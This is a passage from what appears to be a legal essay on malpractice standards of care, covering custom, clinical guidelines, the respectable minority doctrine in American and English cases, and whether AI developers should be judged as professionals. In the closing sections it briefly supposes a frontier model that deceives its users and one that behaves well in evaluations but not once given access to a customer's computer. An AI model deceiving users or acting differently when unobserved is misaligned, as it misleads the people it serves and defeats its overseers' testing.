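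while finding one among patients over 40, at a rate of 2 percent, costs

50 × $10 = $500.

Spending $250,000 to save someone's sight may well be worthwhile, and the Hand formula could support the court's result. But the court did not do the calculation, and it left out the cost of following up false alarms. The profession's age limit reflected a 500-fold difference in risk. The court said this was no defense, but did not explain how large the difference would have to be to count as one.

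Justice Utter and two colleagues who joined his separate opinion agreed with the result, but not with calling the doctors careless. Utter found it illogical for judges without medical training to say that doctors who took all the usual precautions had failed to use reasonable care. He thought the court was really imposing something close to strict liability, because an innocent patient should not bear a loss that a simple test would have prevented.

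Few courts followed *Helling*. By 1979, Karlson and Erwin could find only one decision outside Washington that cited it, and Washington's appeals courts had confined it to its unusual facts. The state legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that required patients to prove a failure to use the skill, care and learning of others in the same profession. An appeals court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1978) that the statute had abolished the *Helling* rule. The state Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year. It read the statute as requiring the skill and care that other doctors possess, which can be more than they usually practice.

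### How many states have left the custom rule

Many states have moved away from custom less dramatically, by asking what a reasonable doctor would have done rather than what doctors usually do. Peters found in a 2000 review of the case law that twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a reasonable physician standard, together about 40 percent of the country. In the 1981 decision that ended Wyoming's locality rule, for example, the state's Supreme Court also held that doctors cannot excuse negligence by showing that others are negligent in the same way. A patient in such a state still needs an expert, but the expert may testify that the usual practice is itself careless.

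The count is disputed. Satz and Vertinsky coded cases and statutes by hand and concluded that custom still plays a critical part in most states and a decisive one in many. The two findings can be partly reconciled, since a court may stop treating custom as conclusive and still give it great weight. Jury instructions add to the confusion. Peters, relying on a memorandum by the plaintiffs' lawyer Larry Stewart, reports that a majority of states now tell jurors to apply a reasonable physician test or something similar. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, say that every American jurisdiction does. The counts depend heavily on how one reads ambiguous wording. The Nebraska court that Peters cites for the traditional rule referred to "customary practices prevailing among reasonable and prudent physicians", which combines both tests. Peters himself considers a precise count virtually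 impossible.

The American Law Institute addressed this dispute in a Restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which its members approved in May 2024. Earlier Restatements covered the subject only in a single section on professional liability, as *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* notes. Under Section 5 of the new Restatement, doctors must provide care that similar providers consider competent in similar circumstances. Doctors' usual practice is relevant evidence, but it does not by itself determine whether care meets that standard.

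An early draft of the Restatement would have presumed that customary practice set the standard, and plaintiffs' lawyers objected strongly. In a January 2024 compromise, the Institute's council dropped the presumption but kept comments that describe prevailing practice as usually competent. One of the Restatement's illustrations shows that a patient can challenge an obsolete custom.

The new test still gives the profession more authority than Hand would have allowed. Hall (2026), one of the three surviving drafters, insists in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* that the standard depends on professional opinion. Jurors may decide that doctors fell short of what doctors consider competent, but they may not substitute their own view of competent care.

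Fifteen years after a major study established that strict glucose control reduces the long-term complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests each year. Under section 5, a patient harmed by that neglect could argue that the usual practice fell below what doctors knew to be competent. Helling would probably lose under the same section, because the experts on both sides agreed that the profession's standards did not call for a routine test at her age. No state has to follow a Restatement, and the American Law Institute acknowledges in its notice about the new standard that states may adopt it to differing degrees.

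### Clinical guidelines as evidence

If the standard is what doctors regard as competent, clinical practice guidelines are a natural place to look for it. Medical societies and public agencies issue these written recommendations for particular conditions, and Stewart and Peck cite an estimate of nearly 3,000 guidelines from more than 350 bodies. A guideline may record what the profession believes its members should do, but it does not prove what they customarily do, since studies that Peters cites found that nearly half of physicians do not follow guidelines.

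Either side may use a guideline, but usually only with an expert's help. A guideline is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as true, and courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The usual exception covers learned treatises. Under the federal rule, an expert must have relied on the text or been questioned about it in cross-examination. An expert must also vouch for it as a reliable authority, unless the judge accepts its reliability without proof. A lawyer may then read the passage aloud, but the jury does not receive the document as an exhibit. State rules are similar.

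Courts and commentators disagree about how much a guideline proves once the jury has heard it. Under the traditional rule, as LSU Law describes it, a document that reflects professional consensus sets the standard. The new Restatement gives guidelines less weight and treats the two parties differently. Under section 6(b), evidence that a doctor complied with a relevant and authoritative guideline may be enough for a jury to find that the doctor met an acceptable standard of care. But a patient cannot get to the jury by showing only that the doctor departed from a guideline.

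Hall illustrates this with breast cancer screening. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an independent expert panel, recommends a mammogram every two years for women at ordinary risk. A doctor follows that advice, and 20 months after the last scan the patient learns she has advanced cancer. She sues, and her expert testifies that yearly scans are preferable. The doctor can get the case to a jury by relying on the Task Force's recommendation, without calling an expert on the standard of care. But if the patient has no expert and relies instead on an American Cancer Society recommendation of yearly scans, her claim fails for lack of evidence.

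Hall justifies this by arguing that a malpractice plaintiff must show that the doctor met no acceptable standard of care. When competent doctors accept several approaches, following any of them is a defense, and departing from one proves little. Guidelines also often describe ideal care, and a doctor can provide less than that without being negligent. Courts treat drug labels similarly. Following a drug's label is evidence of care that can support a verdict for the doctor, but prescribing the drug for another use does not by itself establish negligence, because doctors often have good reasons to do so.

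This justification is convincing where there are several acceptable approaches. It is less convincing where every authoritative body recommends the same minimum precaution, because departing from the guideline is strong evidence that the doctor met no accepted standard. Requiring an expert to confirm this may add expense but little information.

Stewart and Peck object to the whole provision. They argue that no court has held that guidelines constitute a standard of care, or that their use depends on which side offers them. They also consider the rule unfair to patients, who cannot cross-examine a document. Hall replies that section 6(b) leaves the hearsay rules alone and that patients can call experts to attack a guideline. Expert testimony will usually be needed anyway to explain how the guideline applies. Hall relies mainly on *Arpin v. United States* (2008) as precedent. In that case,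 a federal appeals court rejected an expert's view that supervising doctors must always examine a trainee's patients, because Medicare's payment rules did not require it. The court upheld the finding of negligence on another ground, so the case supports him only weakly. The drafters acknowledged that they relied more on general principles than on extensive case law.

Stewart and Peck also question the quality of guidelines, pointing to some that contradict one another or come from authors with conflicts of interest. Hall answers that a good guideline reflects the evidence and the views of many practitioners, while the alternative is an expert who is picked by one side's lawyer and often knows little beyond personal experience. Still, following a guideline does not guarantee that a doctor will win. Hall mentions a trial over prostate cancer screening in which the jury rejected several national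 guidelines that advised caution about the test.

Judges also look at why a professional body wrote its guideline. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2014), two societies whose members examine tissue and cell samples had written guidelines limiting how a plaintiff could prove that a member had misread a sample. A federal appeals court refused to let the guidelines protect the defendant, because the societies had moved out of "disinterested scientific inquiry and into litigation policy" that served their own members.

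## The respectable minority rule

A court can't rely on accepted practice alone to set the standard of care when the profession accepts two practices. The respectable minority rule, also called the two schools of thought doctrine, generally protects a doctor who followed either one. AI developers would want the same protection when experts disagree about their methods, but its value depends on how much support a method needs and who has to prove that support.

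### The tourniquet case

In November 1979 John Chidester, a Pennsylvania surgeon, operated on Billy Jones's leg. He used a tourniquet to keep the area free of blood, tightening and releasing it at intervals. Jones later turned out to have nerve damage and drop foot, which makes it hard to lift the front of the foot. At the 1988 trial, Jones's experts disagreed with Chidester's about whether this use of a tourniquet was acceptable.

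The judge told the jurors that lay people should not have to choose between two respected bodies of medical opinion, and that Chidester would not be liable merely for using a treatment that a "reputable and respected body of medical experts" supported. The jury found for him. Jones appealed, arguing that the judge should have required support from a "considerable number" of doctors.

Pennsylvania's courts had wavered between these two phrases for decades. Both came from a 1922 decision, and later judges relied on whichever they preferred. The trial judge in Jones's case used one to instruct the jury and the other to justify denying Jones a new trial.

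In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled for Jones and ordered a new trial. Justice Papadakos reasoned that because the doctrine is a complete defense, the agreement of a "small minority" of doctors could not be enough. The doctor must have followed a treatment advocated by a "considerable number of recognized and respected professionals" in the field. These professionals' standing is meant to ensure quality, and their number is meant to show general acceptance, though they need not be a majority. Papadakos declined to say how many doctors make a considerable number.

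The same court had shown in 1980 that the number of doctors who support a practice can matter. A patient with a perforated esophagus had waited 16 hours for antibiotics. His own expert conceded that a "small respected body" of doctors would have waited for a final diagnosis, but said that the great majority would not. The court held that this fell far short of a considerable number. Under a test based only on the doctors' standing, the defense might have won on that concession.

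### Three tests

Other states have protected doctors supported by a respectable minority of their profession, whatever its size. In 1967 a federal court in Arizona considered prolotherapy, a treatment for whiplash in which doctors inject a solution where ligaments attach. The profession had not generally accepted the treatment, but the court held that its use was not malpractice as a matter of law because a respectable minority of American physicians used it. The Texas Court of Civil Appeals quoted that decision and adopted the same test in *Hood v. Phillips* (1976).

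The patient in the Texas case, Shelton Hood, had emphysema. In 1966 Dr. John Phillips tried to relieve it by removing a carotid body, a small organ in the neck that senses carbon dioxide in the blood. Phillips had done the operation between 1,200 and 1,500 times and testified that it helped 85 percent of his patients, but he admitted it was highly controversial. Three doctors testified for Hood that it was not an accepted treatment, and one of them said physicians around the world had tried it, found it useless and given it up.

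In *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), the Texas Supreme Court rejected the respectable minority test, which both sides had opposed. It also rejected the considerable number test, because either test could make jurors think that "a poll of the medical profession" sets the standard. The court refused to follow an 1895 Colorado decision under which a doctor who departs from the agreed treatment experiments at his peril, because medicine could not advance under that rule. Texas jurors must decide whether a reasonable and prudent doctor would have used the treatment in the same circumstances, including the doctor's expertise, the patient's health and the state of medical knowledge. The court sent Hood's case back for a new trial.

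The three tests can produce different results. Suppose that of 1,000 surgeons who repair a certain tendon, 960 stitch it and 40, several of them at leading hospitals, use a graft. A recent trial found that grafts damage a nearby nerve in 6 percent of patients, while stitches damage it in 2 percent. A graft is the only option, however, when the tendon is too frayed to hold stitches. A surgeon gives a graft to a patient whose tendon would have held stitches, and the nerve is damaged.

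Under a considerable number test, 40 surgeons out of 1,000 are probably too few. The surgeon loses the complete defense but could still win the case, because the patient must prove negligence in the usual way. Under a respectable minority test, 40 well-regarded surgeons are probably enough, and the surgeon wins. A Texas jury would have to decide whether a prudent surgeon who knew about the trial would have chosen a graft for this patient. It might well say no, though it might say yes for a patient with a frayed tendon.

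If 400 of the 1,000 surgeons used grafts, the surgeon would probably win in Pennsylvania. But the Texas result would not necessarily change, because the trial's findings and the patient's tendon would be the same.

Douglas Rader Brown, then a law student, preferred the Texas test in *Panacea or Pandora's Box* (Brown, 1993), arguing that counting supporters biases juries against experimental treatment even when a patient's condition calls for it. But under the Texas test, a doctor cannot know in advance what a jury will consider prudent, and protecting doctors from that uncertainty is much of the reason for having a special rule. A Texas jury decides nearly the same question as in an ordinary negligence case, though the patient nearly always needs an expert witness.

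In practice the tests are less distinct than their names suggest. Brown quotes versions of the doctrine from more than twenty states, and many of them refer only to a "recognized" or "accepted" method. The Texas Supreme Court listed a 1964 New Jersey decision under the considerable number test, but the phrase Brown quotes from that decision, about a debate "still being fought in the halls of medical schools", does not refer to any number of physicians.

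### Proving that a second school exists

In Pennsylvania, the doctor must prove that there are two schools of thought. The judge first decides whether the doctor's experts have given enough factual support for the jury to hear about the doctrine. If they have, the jury decides whether the second school exists. Justice Zappala, who otherwise agreed with the *Jones* decision, strongly objected to giving the jury this role and would have left the whole question to the judge. In Texas, the patient must prove that no prudent doctor would have used the treatment.

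The Pennsylvania court explained what counts as proof in *Gala v. Hamilton* (1998). In March 1988, two surgeons removed a benign tumor from a nerve in Hiren Gala's neck. They used local anesthesia so that his reactions would help them identify the nerves they touched. They misidentified the nerve inside the tumor and cut it, severing the vagus nerve, which controls the vocal cords. Gala temporarily lost his voice and sued over a lasting speech impediment and trouble swallowing. His expert testified that local anesthesia had restricted the surgeons' view. The defense experts testified that surgeons commonly used local anesthesia for neck operations, and the jury found for the surgeons.

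Gala argued that the judge should not have mentioned two schools of thought unless the surgeons could produce medical literature supporting theirs. He relied on an earlier case about an oral surgeon who injected alcohol near a patient's nerve after pulling a tooth. That surgeon cited a 1975 textbook and an older manual, but neither of his experts had ever given such an injection. An appeals court held that he had not proved a second school.

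The state's highest court rejected Gala's argument. It thought the oral surgeon lost because his experts had no experience with the technique, not because his books were old. Expert testimony alone can be enough. Nobody had published anything on which anesthetic to use for a tumor of the vagus nerve, so a literature requirement would have defeated the surgeons automatically, even though no publication recommended general anesthesia either. Justice Cappy added that doctors pass on much sound knowledge orally, on hospital rounds and at conferences. The patient's lawyer can still point out the lack of literature to the jury.

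Justice Nigro, dissenting with one other justice, thought a school must be more than a "spontaneous agreement among an ad hoc group of colleagues". He would have required literature that the surgeons had consulted before choosing their method. The evidence was thin. Neither surgeon had removed a tumor of the vagus nerve before. One defense expert had often used local anesthesia for neck tumors, but his example of another doctor who did so was a colleague who had operated in India. The other expert agreed that he knew of nobody except the defendants who had used it for this kind of tumor.

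The result therefore depended on how broadly the court described the practice. Many surgeons operated on necks under local anesthesia, but perhaps only these two had used it to remove this kind of tumor from this nerve. The judges in the tugboat case had the same difficulty when they disagreed about whether a custom of carrying radios existed. A defendant will prefer the broader description because it includes more supporters. Nigro's literature requirement would have limited that tactic, but it would also have penalized doctors who perform rare operations that nobody writes about.

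### What the rule leaves out

The rule protects a doctor's choice between accepted methods, but not carelessness in carrying out the chosen method. Chidester could rely on the rule to defend his decision to use a tourniquet, but it would not have helped him if he had forgotten to release the tourniquet. The Texas appeals court's version also required the doctor to follow the minority's own procedures for giving the treatment.

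The rule also does not settle factual disputes. In *Levine v. Rosen* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1992), Fay Levine said she had twice told Dr. Marvin Rosen that one nipple had become discolored and inverted, and that he had told her she was fine. Rosen denied that she had mentioned it. In December 1981 she arranged her own mammogram, which showed signs of cancer. She claimed that Rosen should have acted on her symptoms and that, even without symptoms, he should have ordered a mammogram every year after she turned 50.

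The rule applied to the claim about yearly mammograms. The American Cancer Society recommended them, while the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists recommended only "regular" ones, which Rosen's expert understood to leave the timing to the doctor. But the experts agreed that a sudden change like the one Levine described called for more tests, so the claim about her symptoms depended on who was telling the truth. The court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors which claim the rule applied to.

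Pennsylvania courts have also refused to apply the doctrine to disputed diagnoses. Brown describes a 1989 case in which a doctor diagnosed a two-year-old boy with an upper respiratory infection, and the boy died of pneumonia. The experts disagreed about whether the doctor should have recognized the pneumonia, not about how to treat it, so the trial judge should not have mentioned two schools of thought.

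### Treatments nobody has tried before

A new treatment has no established school of physicians supporting it. On April 4, 1969, the Houston surgeon Denton Cooley implanted the first completely mechanical heart in Haskell Karp, a 47-year-old who had survived four heart attacks. Cooley first tried to repair Karp's heart by cutting out damaged muscle. When that failed, he put in the pump, which his team had tested in seven calves but never in a person. In the Time article *Transplants*, Cooley called the implant "an act of desperation." The pump kept Karp alive for about 64 hours, until a donor heart was available. He died the day after the transplant.

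Karp's widow sued, and the trial judge ended the case without sending it to the jury. The Fifth Circuit affirmed in *Karp v. Cooley* (1974). It expected Texas courts to judge an experimental treatment by the ordinary rules of proof in malpractice cases. The family therefore needed expert testimony on what a reasonable doctor would have done and evidence that the pump had caused Karp's death, and they had neither. All the medical witnesses who addressed the point said Karp was close to death before the operation and again after the failed repair. A pathologist blamed the death mainly on pneumonia, with kidney failure contributing, and considered the pump one of the less likely causes of the kidney failure.

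The obvious expert was Michael DeBakey, president of Baylor's medical school, who had supervised work on similar pumps. He did not want to testify for the family, and the judge excluded his evidence. The appeals court thought his evidence would have shown, at most, that DeBakey did not consider the pump developed under his supervision ready for use in people.

Being the first to try a treatment can thus help or hurt a doctor's defense. Cooley could not have shown that a considerable number of surgeons implanted mechanical hearts. But Karp's family had trouble finding anyone who could say how a careful surgeon implants one, and this favored Cooley because the patient has the burden of proof. A doctor who tries something new on a patient with good alternatives would be in a weaker position, because many experts could testify that a prudent doctor would have used one of them.

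### What informed consent adds

A doctor who chooses an acceptable treatment can still be liable for not telling the patient about its risks. This is a separate claim, for lack of informed consent. When Karp's family brought their case, Texas law measured the doctor's disclosure by what a reasonable doctor would have told the patient. None of the nine physicians who testified said what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed. The family also failed to show that Karp would have refused the operation if he had known more.

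Cooley had good evidence of consent. He had a form drawn up specially for the operation, which Karp signed, that listed the repair, the mechanical heart and the transplant as separate steps. A rabbi who visited Karp almost daily testified that Karp put the odds at 80 to 20 against him and was "proud" that he might be the first person to receive such a device. Mrs. Karp remembered Cooley telling her that the pump would be needed for only about thirty minutes, but the law required her husband's consent, not hers. The operation still became a cautionary tale about when a desperate patient can truly consent, according to McKellar, a historian of artificial hearts (Associated Press, 2019).

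Hood's consent was much more doubtful. Phillips said he had warned Hood of the risk of death, heart attack and stroke, while Hood said Phillips had guaranteed a cure. The Texas Supreme Court held that a jury should decide whom to believe. It treated consent as a separate question from whether the operation was a reasonable treatment, so Phillips would have to answer both claims at the new trial.

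### English law

English courts apply a similar rule, which also began with a jury instruction. John Bolam, a salesman with depression, had electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital in August 1954. The doctor gave him no drug to relax his muscles, and staff did little to hold him still. The convulsions drove the heads of both thigh bones through his hip sockets. Such fractures were extremely rare, and one doctor testified to having seen only one in 50,000 cases. Relaxant drugs would have removed almost all risk of fracture but carried a very small risk of death, according to e-lawresources' summary, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*. Competent doctors disagreed about whether to use them.

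In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), Mr Justice McNair of the Queen's Bench Division told the jurors that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". They did not have to decide which practice was better. But a doctor could not "pig-headedly" keep using an old technique after substantially all informed opinion had turned against it. The jurors also had to judge the treatment by what doctors knew in 1954, when the patient was treated. They found for the hospital.

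The *Bolam* test resembles the American respectable minority test, since it requires a responsible body of opinion and sets no minimum size. It is also broader than Pennsylvania's doctrine because it covers diagnosis as well as treatment.

For forty years it was unclear whether an English judge could reject the evidence of respected experts. The House of Lords, then the highest court, settled the question in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with croup when his breathing failed and his heart stopped, leaving him with severe brain damage. The Law Gazette reported that the hospital admitted a doctor should have come when a nurse called. Putting a tube into his windpipe would have prevented the injury. But the hospital argued that the doctor would not have done this even if she had come, and that a competent doctor could have made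 the same choice. Each side called a leading specialist, and the trial judge accepted that both represented responsible opinion.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge does not have to accept a body of opinion just because distinguished experts hold it. According to the passage quoted in isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a defendant sometimes cannot satisfy the judge that the opinion is reasonable or responsible. The opinion has to withstand logical analysis, but he expected that judges would rarely find that it didn't. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* explains that Patrick's family lost because the Lords considered the hospital's expert opinion logical.

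English and Scottish law now apply a different standard to advising patients than to treating them. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risk, whether or not other doctors would disclose it. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. In *Bolam*, the jury judged the lack of warning by what competent doctors thought proper, and one of the hospital's psychiatrists said he mentioned the risk of fracture only if a patient asked. Following such a practice would no longer be a sufficient defense if the risk was material and the patient could understand it.

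The doctor must also tell the patient about reasonable alternative treatments. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered who decides which alternatives are reasonable. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died in April 2012 after fluid around his heart stopped it from filling. A cardiologist had not offered him anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because the diagnosis was uncertain and he had told her he had no pain. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs and let him choose.

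The court held that the *Bolam* test applies to this question, so the family lost. Its press summary of the *McCulloch* decision (2023) gives the example of a doctor who identifies ten possible treatments and considers only four reasonable. The doctor must explain the benefits and material risks of those four, but does not have to mention the other six if a responsible body of doctors would support ruling them out. The judges feared that a broader duty would overwhelm patients with information and force doctors to describe treatments they considered inappropriate.

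The family's lawyers objected that what patients learn would then depend on which doctor they saw. This objection is serious when the profession is divided. A doctor in a responsible minority may sincerely regard the majority's treatment as unreasonable, so the patient may never hear that most doctors would have offered it. The rule then protects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the doctor's silence about the alternative.

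### The danger of friendly experts

The main criticism of the respectable minority rule is that it lets a doctor escape liability for bad practice by finding a few friendly experts. Brown, who interviewed Justice Papadakos by telephone, thought this worry lay behind the *Jones* decision, since one respected colleague might have been enough under the older wording. Brown notes that the court in a 1984 Illinois case applied the doctrine when a single doctor had supported the treatment. Pennsylvania now requires support from a considerable number of doctors, but *Gala* allows the defendant's own experts to establish that support by testifying that many others agree.

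Justice McDermott gave the usual answer in a separate opinion in *Jones*. Skilled doctors disagree about whether to operate or wait, or from which side to reach the diseased part, and lay people cannot settle these questions. Letting juries choose freely between two schools would also be unfair. Patients injured by one school's method could call experts from the other, so doctors might lose whichever method they used.

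That is a good reason not to let a jury decide which school is right, but it does not justify accepting everything the experts say. Jurors can decide how many doctors use a method without deciding whether it is the best one, and a court could reasonably demand better evidence of that number than one witness's impression. A judge can also examine the experts' reasoning, as *Bolitho* requires. In the tourniquet case, the judge could have asked whether Chidester's experts had considered the risk to the nerve and could explain why a clear view justified that risk.

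Examining the reasons is also a better safeguard than counting supporters. A count would have protected surgeons who performed radical mastectomies, but not those who tried a new and better operation that still had too few supporters. But a test of logic has limits when the evidence is poor. In *McCulloch* no clinical trial had shown whether anti-inflammatory drugs reduce fluid around the heart. The expert who favored them relied on patients who had recovered after taking them. The expert who opposed them pointed out that patients often recover without treatment and that McCulloch had a history of stomach trouble. The trial judge found both views logical, so the hospital won, because the family had to prove negligence.

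## Whether AI developers should be judged as professionals

Courts developed the respectable minority rule for doctors, and they hold most other occupations to ordinary reasonable care. An AI developer defending a disputed alignment method could therefore rely on the rule only if a court treated alignment work as a profession, or gave a respected minority similar weight without calling the work a profession. American courts have so far refused to treat software developers as professionals, and legal scholars disagree about whether AI developers should be treated differently.

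### Which occupations count as professions

A profession in the legal sense largely decides for itself whether its members have been careful. Skill alone does not give an occupation that status. The Wisconsin truck driver had to use his special knowledge, but a jury still decided whether he had been careful. Most legal scholars agree that medicine and law qualify as professions. *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, in Communications of the ACM, lists scattered decisions that also accepted accountants, architects, engineers, social workers and sports coaches. The second *Restatement of Torts* would add pilots, electricians and plumbers, while a 2020 volume of the third *Restatement* argues for including insurance agents but not construction contractors.

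Judges usually decide whether an occupation is a profession by looking for certain traits. *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992) concerned a supplier's failure to deliver a custom billing system. A federal court in New Jersey said that "a profession is not a business" and listed what a profession requires, including long formal training, a license, a strict code of ethics, a system of discipline and a duty to put social responsibility ahead of money. *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020) found that every court to consider the question had refused to call software developers professionals. No state requires them to be licensed. A national council of engineering examiners introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but only 81 people had taken it by 2018, when the council announced that it would stop offering the exam.

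In those lawsuits, the customers wanted the developers treated as professionals, and the developers resisted. Professional status increases liability, because a client can usually recover purely financial losses from a professional, and a professional cannot disclaim malpractice by contract. An AI developer that claimed this status to get the respectable minority rule would probably have to accept both consequences. Although no defendant in those cases wanted professional status, the missing traits would count just as much against one that did.

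Courts can also withdraw their deference. They once treated architects and engineers much like doctors, on the theory that nobody could predict exactly how a building would behave. As the science improved, judges grew more willing to overrule custom. In a 1953 California case over a roof with rafters 36 inches apart instead of the customary 24, the court gave more weight to a stress calculation than to an architect's testimony about usual practice. In 1984 the Kansas Supreme Court called the work of architects and engineers an exact science, unlike that of doctors and lawyers. Many courts still cite the professional standard in building disputes, however. Nobody has an equivalent of the stress calculation for alignment, which is one reason to think that alignment researchers resemble doctors more than engineers.

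AI may also come under malpractice law because, as Tobey points out in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, AI software is replacing people who already face professional liability. A court might then judge a chatbot's medical advice by medical standards. Those standards would define good advice, but they would not establish whether the developer had trained the model carefully.

### Choi's argument

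Choi considers the list of traits a relic of early twentieth-century sociology, which tried to explain what set gentlemanly occupations apart from common ones. It also gets the history wrong, because courts began deferring to doctors when medicine had little prestige and its practitioners were fighting among themselves. Choi would instead apply a professional standard when three conditions hold together:

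- practitioners have to rely on judgment because the science is uncertain;
- that uncertainty makes some bad outcomes inevitable, even for competent people;
- society badly needs the service anyway.

Electricians do not qualify as professionals, because they largely agree on safe practice and a jury can tell what they should have done. Barbers do not qualify because they rarely injure anyone. Keeping tigers is risky and uncertain, but tiger keepers do not qualify either, because society can do without the activity.

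*AI Malpractice* (Choi 2024) applies this test to the people who build AI models. Choi calls the professional standard customary care. It replaces reasonable care and may be stricter or more lenient, since a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would.

Choi's earlier article illustrates the difference with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing expanded its role late in the design process without a full new approval. A jury applying reasonable care might well condemn both decisions. Under customary care, it would have to decide whether they met the formal standard for aviation software and the usual practice of people who write it. Choi thinks experts might have found the decisions routine, even if outsiders find them shocking, but might also have found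 Boeing's hurried process inadequate.

Choi finds the need for judgment less clear-cut for AI modelers than for ordinary programmers. Modelers choose a network structure, a learning algorithm and some settings before training starts. They can't predict from theory which choices will work best, so they rely on trial and error. But the choices that work fall within a fairly narrow range, much of the work on training data is routine, and modelers can measure errors more easily than programmers can. Choi concludes that modelers meet the judgment condition for now, but that experts may come to agree on baseline practices.

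Choi is more confident that some bad outcomes are inevitable. A model only approximates the world, so some of its mistakes will hurt people even when its makers are competent. Choi includes cases where a system's built-in objective differs from what its user wants.

The case for deference fails on the need for the service. Choi thought in 2024 that people would suffer acutely without doctors or lawyers, but that AI mostly enhanced existing services. Choi also doubted that courts should let an occupation govern itself when many of its leaders say self-governance cannot work. Some of the field's best-known researchers had signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

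Choi therefore prefers strict liability for the near term. The precedent is aviation, which the first *Restatement of Torts* classed as ultrahazardous in 1938 because pilots could not reliably control aircraft, an aircraft out of control could do serious harm, and flying was not yet common or essential. Lawmakers understood the promise of air travel but still made those who profited from it pay for crashes. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would have courts apply customary care to questions that still divide experts and reasonable care to questions on which experts agree.

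### How well the argument fits alignment

Alignment seems to require more judgment than the modeling work Choi describes. A modeler can test two learning rates and see which produces fewer errors. A developer has no comparable test for deciding which human judgments to reward, or for predicting whether a model that behaved well in an evaluation will behave well when it has access to a customer's computer. Choi acknowledges that generative systems are harder to measure and that AI often performs worse in the real world than in tests.

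Choi's view that AI is not yet essential is now the most dated part of the argument. By 2025 Sharma, in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, described AI as being everywhere, with people using it for medical advice and companionship and judges using it to write opinions. But Choi's condition requires AI to be essential, not just widely used. Doctors get deference partly because they have to treat the sickest patients, and fear of lawsuits might lead them to avoid those patients. An AI developer can usually do more testing before it releases an agent or gives it access to bank accounts. Even a society that depends on AI will seldom need a particular company to release a particular agent this month. The argument for deference is stronger in exceptional cases, such as a diagnostic tool for patients who would otherwise wait months for care.

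Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell in 2024, agreed that strict liability is the better rule for now but called the analysis of essential services slightly perfunctory. She also pointed out that the conditions are vague. A judge would have to decide when uncertainty is "substantial" or a service "essential", and that decision could become a precedent that is hard to change. This is a serious problem in a field that changes as fast as AI, because a court that declared alignment a profession in 2027 might still be deferring to the profession's customs after researchers had found reliable ways to measure alignment.

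Crootof uses OpenAI to show how the choice between reasonable care and customary care could change the outcome of a case. The company had published an account of many of ChatGPT's risks in March 2023, so the harms were foreseeable. Under reasonable care, a jury could find that its precautions were insufficient or its release too broad. Under customary care, OpenAI could argue that it did more than most similar companies, and that there was no custom of responsible release for it to violate. Customary care would therefore give the most protection to fields with few customs.

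Choi is more open to deference in an essay on negligence published a few months after *AI Malpractice*. The essay says customary care is "arguably" the better fit for AI, because practices change too quickly for a single standard and different approaches need room to develop. Customary care would also make experts testify about what the industry actually does, and would still catch obviously unacceptable practices. The two positions are compatible if one reads the essay as advice to courts that have already chosen negligence over strict liability.

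### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

Sharma would first create a profession of AI engineering. Nobody could build commercial AI products without a license, which would require standardized training and proof of competence. Engineers would have to follow technical and ethical rules written by their own profession, and tribunals of their peers could end the careers of those who broke those rules.

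Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some of them in four weeks. Researchers who later evaluated the tools found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested them, which her scheme would treat as malpractice. The researchers concluded that none of the tools was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some.

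Sharma also responds to Choi, who hesitates to treat AI engineers as professionals because the field is young and has not agreed on standards. Sharma considers these reasons to professionalize the field, since a professional body would force engineers to develop standards. She doubts that changing the standard of care in court would reform the industry without such institutions.

Licensing would probably work best against the kind of error she describes, where competent people already know the right method. It would do less about a frontier model that deceives its users even though its developers used the best methods available, because an examiner can test only what the field knows. A license to build commercial products also might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. And the engineers on the tribunals might work for the companies whose practices they were judging, which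 could make them slow to condemn those practices.

### Doctors and AI developers compared

Licensing matters to this comparison mainly because it defines who belongs to the profession. When a court asks whether a responsible minority of doctors supports a treatment, it knows whom to count. Without licenses, a developer could count academics, engineers at small companies or its own staff as the minority that supports its approach, and the other side would have no clear basis to object.

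Professionals also owe duties that an employer cannot override. A hospital may not order a doctor to harm a patient for profit, and a doctor who obeys such an order can lose the right to practice. Sharma wants AI engineers to have a similar duty to the public, so that they could refuse to release a product early. She argues that they now act at the direction of companies seeking profit. In his history of professions, the sociologist Elliott Krause found that engineers who report their employers over safety usually lose their jobs and struggle to find others. When a researcher testifies that a method was sound, the testimony may therefore reflect a business decision rather than an independent professional opinion.

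Medicine has a much larger shared record of results than AI development. Surgeons in different hospitals perform the same operation on thousands of patients and publish what happens. AI companies keep much of what they learn to themselves, and they replace their models so often that experience with one may be of little use with the next. Sharma hopes that a profession would let engineers exchange safety information across companies. Until engineers can do this, outside experts will struggle to show that a minority method causes more accidents than the usual one, and the field will struggle to correct its mistakes.

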